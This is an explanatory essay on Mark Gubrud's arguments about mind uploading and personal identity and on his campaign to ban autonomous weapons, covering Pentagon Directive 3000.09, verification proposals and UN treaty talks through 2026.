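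The most important disagreement was over whether "pattern" is just another name for a soul. Torres drew a letter H in red dots and then replaced them with blue ones. The H survives, and nothing non-physical has to pass from the red dots to the blue. A mind could survive a change of material in the same way if it depends only on how its parts are organised. We can describe the H separately from the dots without believing that it is made of a second substance. Gubrud answered that an H exists only for someone who can read it, and asked who would read a mind. Torres replied that the letters would not vanish if everyone died.

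Torres is right about souls. A soul, as people usually imagine it, is a particular thing that can be in only one place, while a pattern can be in many places at once. But this difference makes a pattern less useful for escaping death. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity instead assume that a mind is a particular concrete thing. Gubrud could therefore drop the accusation about souls and keep most of his conclusion.

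Philosophers call the book itself a "type" and each printed copy a "token". Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that uploading loses the token but argues that saving the type may be worth it. This is a more honest offer than Moravec's. Ruth might accept it, much as she might want a child or her life's work to outlive her, but she would have to want more of Ruth in the world, not just to stay alive herself.

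Torres had good reason to complain that Gubrud had ignored the philosophy. In a passage from "Bursting the Balloon" that Torres quotes in *Notes to Why "Why Transhumanism Won't Work" Won't Work* (2010), Gubrud looks over the literature on identity and says his impulse is to bulldoze it. He told commenters that before writing the paper he hadn't read Derek Parfit, probably the most influential modern writer on the subject. As a result, he treated a serious theory as a verbal trick. This is a good reason to distrust his account of the opposing view, but it doesn't make his conclusion false.

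Torres largely shared that conclusion. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose *Future Minds* presents personal identity as a serious challenge to transhumanism, Torres thought that a person needs continuity in space and time as well as a preserved pattern. Torres concluded that an upload "would fail to be me", but later added that this applied to scanning, and that gradual replacement seemed to preserve both kinds of continuity. After many hostile comments, Torres and Gubrud agreed that scanning would not preserve the person but still disagreed about gradual replacement.

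### Body, mind or neither?

Gubrud's position is closest to the theory that a person survives through bodily or biological continuity. A commenter named Jake tested it with a hypothetical woman who loses all her memories and starts again in a foreign country, with a new language. Jake thought she would be a new person, but Gubrud thought she would be the same woman without her memory. Asked whether he would rather lose all his memories or his body, Gubrud said that the first "feels like death" and that the second, if it included his brain, certainly was death. He would choose to lose his body, however, if he could keep his brain and promptly get a new body. He therefore seems to think that survival requires a living brain, even though he writes elsewhere that "I am my body".

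The brain doesn't have to be active all the time for someone to remain the same person. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), Kenneth Hayworth, who defends uploading, imagines surgeons who cool a patient's brain until it stops working, then warm it up again an hour later. The patient should wake as if from an anaesthetic. This is a problem for anyone who thinks survival requires unbroken consciousness, but less of a problem for Gubrud, because the same brain is there before and after.

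Parfit offers a third position, that identity is not what matters. On his view, once we know all the physical and psychological facts about Ruth and the simulation, there is no further fact about whether it is really her. He thinks she has reason to care instead about psychological continuity, even if more than one successor is continuous with her. Max More, a leading transhumanist, cited Parfit against Gubrud in 2000.

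Gubrud accepts the first half of this. If someone rebuilt a person from a frozen head after 200 years, he wrote, there would be no objective fact about whether it was the same person. A commenter named Carl raised the most damaging objection, which was that if there is no such fact, Gubrud can't also insist that biological continuity is the one true account of identity. Gubrud denied having made either claim, but he had come close to both. Without a further fact, calling Ruth dead is partly a decision about how to use the word in a case it was never meant for. Giulio Prisco, another transhumanist, decided differently and said he would accept the upload as himself.

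Gubrud can still say that the machine destroyed Ruth's brain, and that no discovery in physics requires her to count a copy as survival. These points are enough to rebut a salesman who promises her immortality, but they don't show that she is mistaken if she understands them and cares more about the pattern.

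## Why did he want autonomous weapons banned, and where did he draw the line?

Gubrud wanted to ban autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. He thought a machine should never decide to use violence, and he expected that a race to build such weapons would make war between major powers more likely. He drew the line at the point where a weapon no longer needs a person to complete an attack, but he allowed a list of exceptions.

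He traces the idea of a ban to 1988, when a US Navy air defence system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. He was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, working on arms control proposals for nanotechnology. One of his first proposals, he recalls in his 2016 IEEE Spectrum guest essay *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, was a ban on machines deciding to kill. The airliner is an awkward example because he accepts that human error seems to have been decisive, though he also blames the crew's reliance on complex automation under time pressure. If he is right, a human decision is a safeguard only when the person has the time and information to make it.

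### His part in the campaign

Gubrud says people mostly stared at him when he raised the idea of a ban, until the United States began using armed drones in 2001. He and Altmann called for a prohibition in 2004, and Altmann co-founded ICRAC in 2009. Gubrud presented the first version of the group's Berlin Statement at its first conference in 2010. ICRAC's founding mission statement had only suggested discussing whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill. The Berlin Statement called it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and demanded that at least one person be legally accountable for every such decision.

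In 2012 Human Rights Watch began to organise the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that ICRAC helped found. The coalition took its case to Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Gubrud read out ICRAC's opening statement there on 13 April 2015. In the statement, which Gubrud (2015) posted as *ICRAC opening statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, ICRAC asked for a legally binding ban and raised the use of "less-than-lethal" robots by police and border guards.

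His formal status in ICRAC is less clear. The biography for his 2013 talk, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, lists him as a member. A joint post from April 2014 is signed "Mark Gubrud and ICRAC's Juergen Altmann", and in 2015 ICRAC introduced him as a "guest". His membership had probably lapsed by then, though he still spoke in the group's name. He presented his longest account of the moral case as a personal view that ICRAC had not endorsed.

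### Machines should not decide to kill

In his 2012 essay *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Gubrud argues that campaigners need to declare a new principle, because a complete ban on autonomous weapons can't be derived from the existing laws of war, whose drafters never faced this threat.

Gubrud argued that anyone who fires a weapon, even a drone operator in a padded chair, accepts responsibility for killing another person. He also argued that communities feel their losses and can decide to stop fighting. He feared that automated forces would fight on after people would have stopped, because no government would program its weapons to consider that the government itself might be in the wrong.

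His principle has four parts:

- **Control.** A person must make every decision to start violence, even against another machine.
- **Responsibility.** Someone must answer for each use of force against a particular target at a particular time and place. A commander who releases a robot into circumstances nobody can foresee is only pretending to accept responsibility.
- **Dignity.** People have a right not to be killed, hurt or coerced on a machine's decision.
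- **Sovereignty.** Humanity must not hand its conflicts over to technology that it can no longer stop.

Gubrud appealed to a revulsion that he thought almost everyone shared, without claiming to prove his case, and hoped that revulsion would drive a global movement. A 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one, with military personnel among the most opposed. Revulsion doesn't show that the weapons are wrong, though it may win support for a treaty. The argument about responsibility is better because it gives a reason that someone who feels no revulsion could accept.

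He also raised the difficult case of a missile that could call off its attack if it detected people near the target. The machine would in effect decide whether they lived, yet few people would object. His principle can allow this missile if it forbids machines only to *start* violence, because a person has already ordered the attack and the machine can only cancel it.

### Why he did not rely on robots' mistakes

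Other campaigners relied more on the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2013) cited its report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, which found that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet key provisions of that law. The report also warned that it would be unclear whom to hold legally responsible.

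Gubrud agreed that the robots of the time could not reliably tell civilians from combatants. But soldiers also misjudge figures in smoke or shadow, so the law can hardly demand perfection from machines. A commander who knew a weapon's limits might lawfully accept some risk of a mistake, as commanders already do with human troops. Even deciding what harm is "excessive" relies largely on examples and precedents, which a programmer could put in a database.

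He also argued that a robot that recognises armed people could well kill fewer civilians than a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building where civilians might be. He concluded that if poor recognition were the main objection, the remedy would be to regulate autonomous weapons until the technology was good enough.

A ban based only on machines' mistakes would lose its justification as machines made fewer of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told diplomats at the 2015 Geneva meeting that AI had already matched people at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, as Gubrud reported on his blog for The New Atlantis (2015).

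### The danger of a robotic arms race

Gubrud's second reason was that opposing networks of autonomous weapons might start a war that neither government wanted, a risk that does not depend on how accurately the weapons shoot. In 1997 he had already worried that new weapons would reward whoever struck first.

Gubrud feared that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war", much like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs interacted faster than people could follow and the Dow Jones share index briefly lost almost a tenth of its value. The market soon recovered most of the loss, but nuclear powers might not recover from a flash war. Rival militaries would design their systems in secret, so nobody could test how they would behave together. He noted that in several Cold War crises, one or a few people had chosen not to take the next step toward war, whereas a machine would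 follow its program.

The political scientist Frank Sauer makes a similar case in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). He also shares Gubrud's older fear of a surprise attack on nuclear forces, and thinks small, stealthy or low-flying swarms could pose that threat even with conventional explosives.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the US policy on autonomous weapons, took the danger of a flash war seriously. He proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for these weapons and keep people in the network as a "human fuse". Gubrud replied that people would struggle to stay calm while machines were reporting an attack, and that fighting might begin before they recognized a false alarm. He also thought that states unable to agree on a simple ban were even less likely to agree on complicated rules.

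The first part of his reply is persuasive, but the second is doubtful. States often accept rules of conduct because such rules let them keep their weapons. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to avoid dangerous incidents between their navies, and neither side had to give up a ship.

### Could states regulate without a ban?

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be unworkable and ethically questionable. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a 2012 Opinio Juris post introducing their essay, Anderson explains that autonomy will arrive in small steps, often in parts of a machine other than its weapons. Engineers might first automate how a fighter aircraft flies so that it can keep up with enemy aircraft. Once it manoeuvres faster than a pilot can think, they will find it hard not to automate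 its weapons too. A treaty written around an imagined robot soldier could fail to cover what armies build, and could prohibit precise weapons that spare civilians.

Anderson and Waxman preferred that states review each new weapon under the existing law of war, explain their reasoning and gradually develop common standards. They also urged the United States to be less secretive, so that it could shape those standards before others did.

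Gubrud accepted their forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage reproduced in *Stopping killer robots* (Payne, 2014), he quotes their prediction that people will move gradually from full command to partial command and then to oversight, and asks how anyone could remain in control at the end of that process. If every step looks small, a government that judges each weapon separately may never find a clear point to stop.

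Another weakness of national reviews is that they may not prevent an arms race. A reviewer asks whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, so two countries could each approve every weapon they own and still make a war between them more likely. But states can begin reviews immediately, without waiting for rivals to sign a treaty.

### What the Pentagon's policy required

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, the first openly declared national policy on autonomous weapons. In a 2013 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which ICRAC reposted as *US killer robot policy*, Gubrud argued that the directive neither promised that a human would always decide when a robot kills nor imposed a ten-year moratorium, though many people had read it in one of those ways. A Pentagon spokesman told him that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything"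 and that the ten-year expiry date was routine.

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon did not define "appropriate", and Gubrud thought the required judgment could be no more than deciding to send out a robot that would then choose its own targets.

Before development and again before use, three senior officials had to certify most weapons meant to choose and attack targets by themselves with lethal or physical force. They had to confirm, for example, that engineers had tested the weapon rigorously and that trained operators could understand its controls and shut it down. In cases of urgent military need, the Pentagon could waive every requirement except the legal review. Gubrud expected armies to allow more autonomy in desperate combat, when caution mattered most, and the waiver would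 make that easier.

But he objected most to the exemption for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. These weapons needed no senior certification, even if they were designed to kill people. They could find, track and rank possible targets and decide when to fire. The operator only had to "select" the target, and the Pentagon defined selection as "the determination" that a target "is to be engaged". In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) ask whether an operator would have to move a cursor over the target or could simply say "Go".

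### A missile that looks for its own ship

Gubrud's main example was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was developing for deployment in 2018. The missile could steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among others and plan its final approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon confirmed to the New York Times reporter John Markoff that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

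In "Semi-Autonomous Weapons in Plato's Cave", another article for the Bulletin, Gubrud (2015) explains why he considered that classification wrong. As the missile approaches an unknown ship, its sensors collect radar and infrared signals, which weather or enemy countermeasures may distort. Its computers compare the signals with a database and produce a score, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. The designers can set the threshold high, but if they demanded certainty, the missile would never hit anything. An officer may have chosen an enemy cruiser as the target, but the missile decides whether the object in front of it is that cruiser or a cruise liner.

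Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz answered that a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has decided which particular targets it should engage. They preferred not to say that weapons make "decisions", because the word raises confusing questions about free will. Scharre has since changed at least his language, telling 80,000 Hours that an autonomous weapon is one "making its own decisions on the battlefield".

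Their distinction has some merit, because an officer who sends a missile after a known warship has made a more specific choice than one who tells it to destroy any tank it meets. But the missile still has to identify its target at the end of the flight, when a mistake would kill the wrong people. Gubrud joked that even the Terminator would count as semi-autonomous if a person had named its victim.

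He also criticised fellow campaigners who treated killer robots as a problem for the future. In an email quoted by Etopia News in 2015, he complained that they were ignoring the arms race already under way. Almost all the weapons in that race fitted the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous.

### "Autonomy without mystery"

Gubrud instead defined autonomy by how a weapon operates. In his view, a weapon is autonomous if it can complete an attack without further human intervention, however intelligent it is, and whether or not a person could override it or it is doing what its owner intended. He called this "autonomy without mystery".

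Scharre and Horowitz pointed out that many familiar weapons would then count. Germany's Wren torpedo homed in on the noise of ships' propellers in the Second World War, and many modern missiles find their targets only after launch. If these are autonomous weapons, they argued, the whole debate is a fuss about nothing. Gubrud replied that the fuss was about what comes next. A treaty could exempt old weapons, as a rule against guns might exempt antiques, but he preferred to list each type and say how to treat it:

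| Type of weapon | Gubrud's proposal |
|---|---|
| Landmines, and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates | Leave to other treaties |
| Automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells | Allow under human supervision, with limited range and no automatic return fire |
| Weapons that need only a human "Go" | Require a deliberate and recorded human decision |
| Weapons that hunt for their targets, such as the anti-ship missile | Ban, or at least limit strictly |
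| Weapons that seek a general class of target or set their own priorities | Never allow |

Defensive systems are the clearest exception to his principle. A ship's Phalanx gun may have only seconds to destroy an incoming missile, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Gubrud would allow such systems to protect places and vehicles with people in them, provided they normally stay switched off and never target people. But he admitted that human supervisors had often failed to stop mistaken attacks by other air defences, with deadly results.

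Sauer instead calls these systems "automatic" because they repeat programmed actions against objects in a controlled setting, and reserves "autonomous" for weapons that operate in open, changing environments. He acknowledges that the distinction is artificial. Gubrud's definition is easier to apply, but states must still make hard choices about which weapons to exempt, and they will want to protect weapons they already own.

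He accepted that this would take bargaining, and wrote that "where one draws the line is less important than that it is drawn somewhere". This makes more sense as a claim about the details than taken literally, since the Pentagon had also drawn a line and he spent years attacking it. On that reading, states can disagree about an old torpedo as long as the line stops later weapons from taking over more and more of the decision.

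### How inspectors could check

An obvious objection to any ban is that nobody could verify it. A remotely controlled drone might become autonomous with a change of software, and no army would let foreigners read its code. Gubrud and Altmann's answer in 2013 was to check for human control, not for the absence of autonomy. Their scheme would leave evidence that a person had ordered each attack:

1. The operator's console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
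2. A tamper-proof recorder computes a "hash" of these data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. It stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the code from the console.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, which reveal no military secrets. The state keeps the full records.
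5. If someone suspects an illegal attack, the state produces the record. Inspectors check that it matches the code and that the command came before the shot.

The scheme can show that someone gave an order, but not that they thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or even on "preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, that would rule out many attacks, since anyone firing at a target beyond the horizon depends on processed sensor data.

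Gubrud and Altmann recognised that a state could also prepare an autonomous mode in secret and switch it on only when war began. They expected large-scale testing to be hard to hide from intelligence agencies, and said weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures. The glass boxes are therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious killing than to preventing the arms race that worried Gubrud most. In a follow-up post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), he and Altmann argued that the chance of exposure would still outweigh an uncertain military advantage.

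### The policy since 2023

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. It set up a working group to support the senior reviews and required weapons that use AI to follow the department's AI ethical principles. It also changed "a human operator" to "an operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, though an operator is still a person. The Pentagon waived senior review for some supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, whereas Gubrud would have allowed automatic defence only where people were at risk.

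The revision left the semi-autonomous category in place. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who had overseen the office that rewrote the directive, describes the category as covering something like today's precision-guided weapons. He also says the rule that a human must always be "in the loop" is a myth. Gubrud had said the same in 2013. They agree about what the policy permits, but Horowitz defends it as responsible oversight and Gubrud considers it permission to go ahead with autonomous weapons.

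The directive was still the Pentagon's overarching framework in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. That April, the policy group ARI proposed in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might prevent some reflexive approvals, but Gubrud and Altmann's standard also depends on what the person knows.

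### Where the UN talks stand

At the 2015 meeting Gubrud attended, representatives of 88 countries widely agreed that controlling these weapons was important but did not agree on how to do it, according to Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015). Only a small group, including Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See, called for a ban. By November 2026, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

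That October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol, or new treaty section, by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons a few days later.

On 20 November the conference in Geneva agreed to less. States told their expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028 but did not agree to start negotiating a protocol, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*. They left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. Because the CCW works by consensus, a few military powers could block a binding text even if most states want one. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind the powers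 that stayed out.
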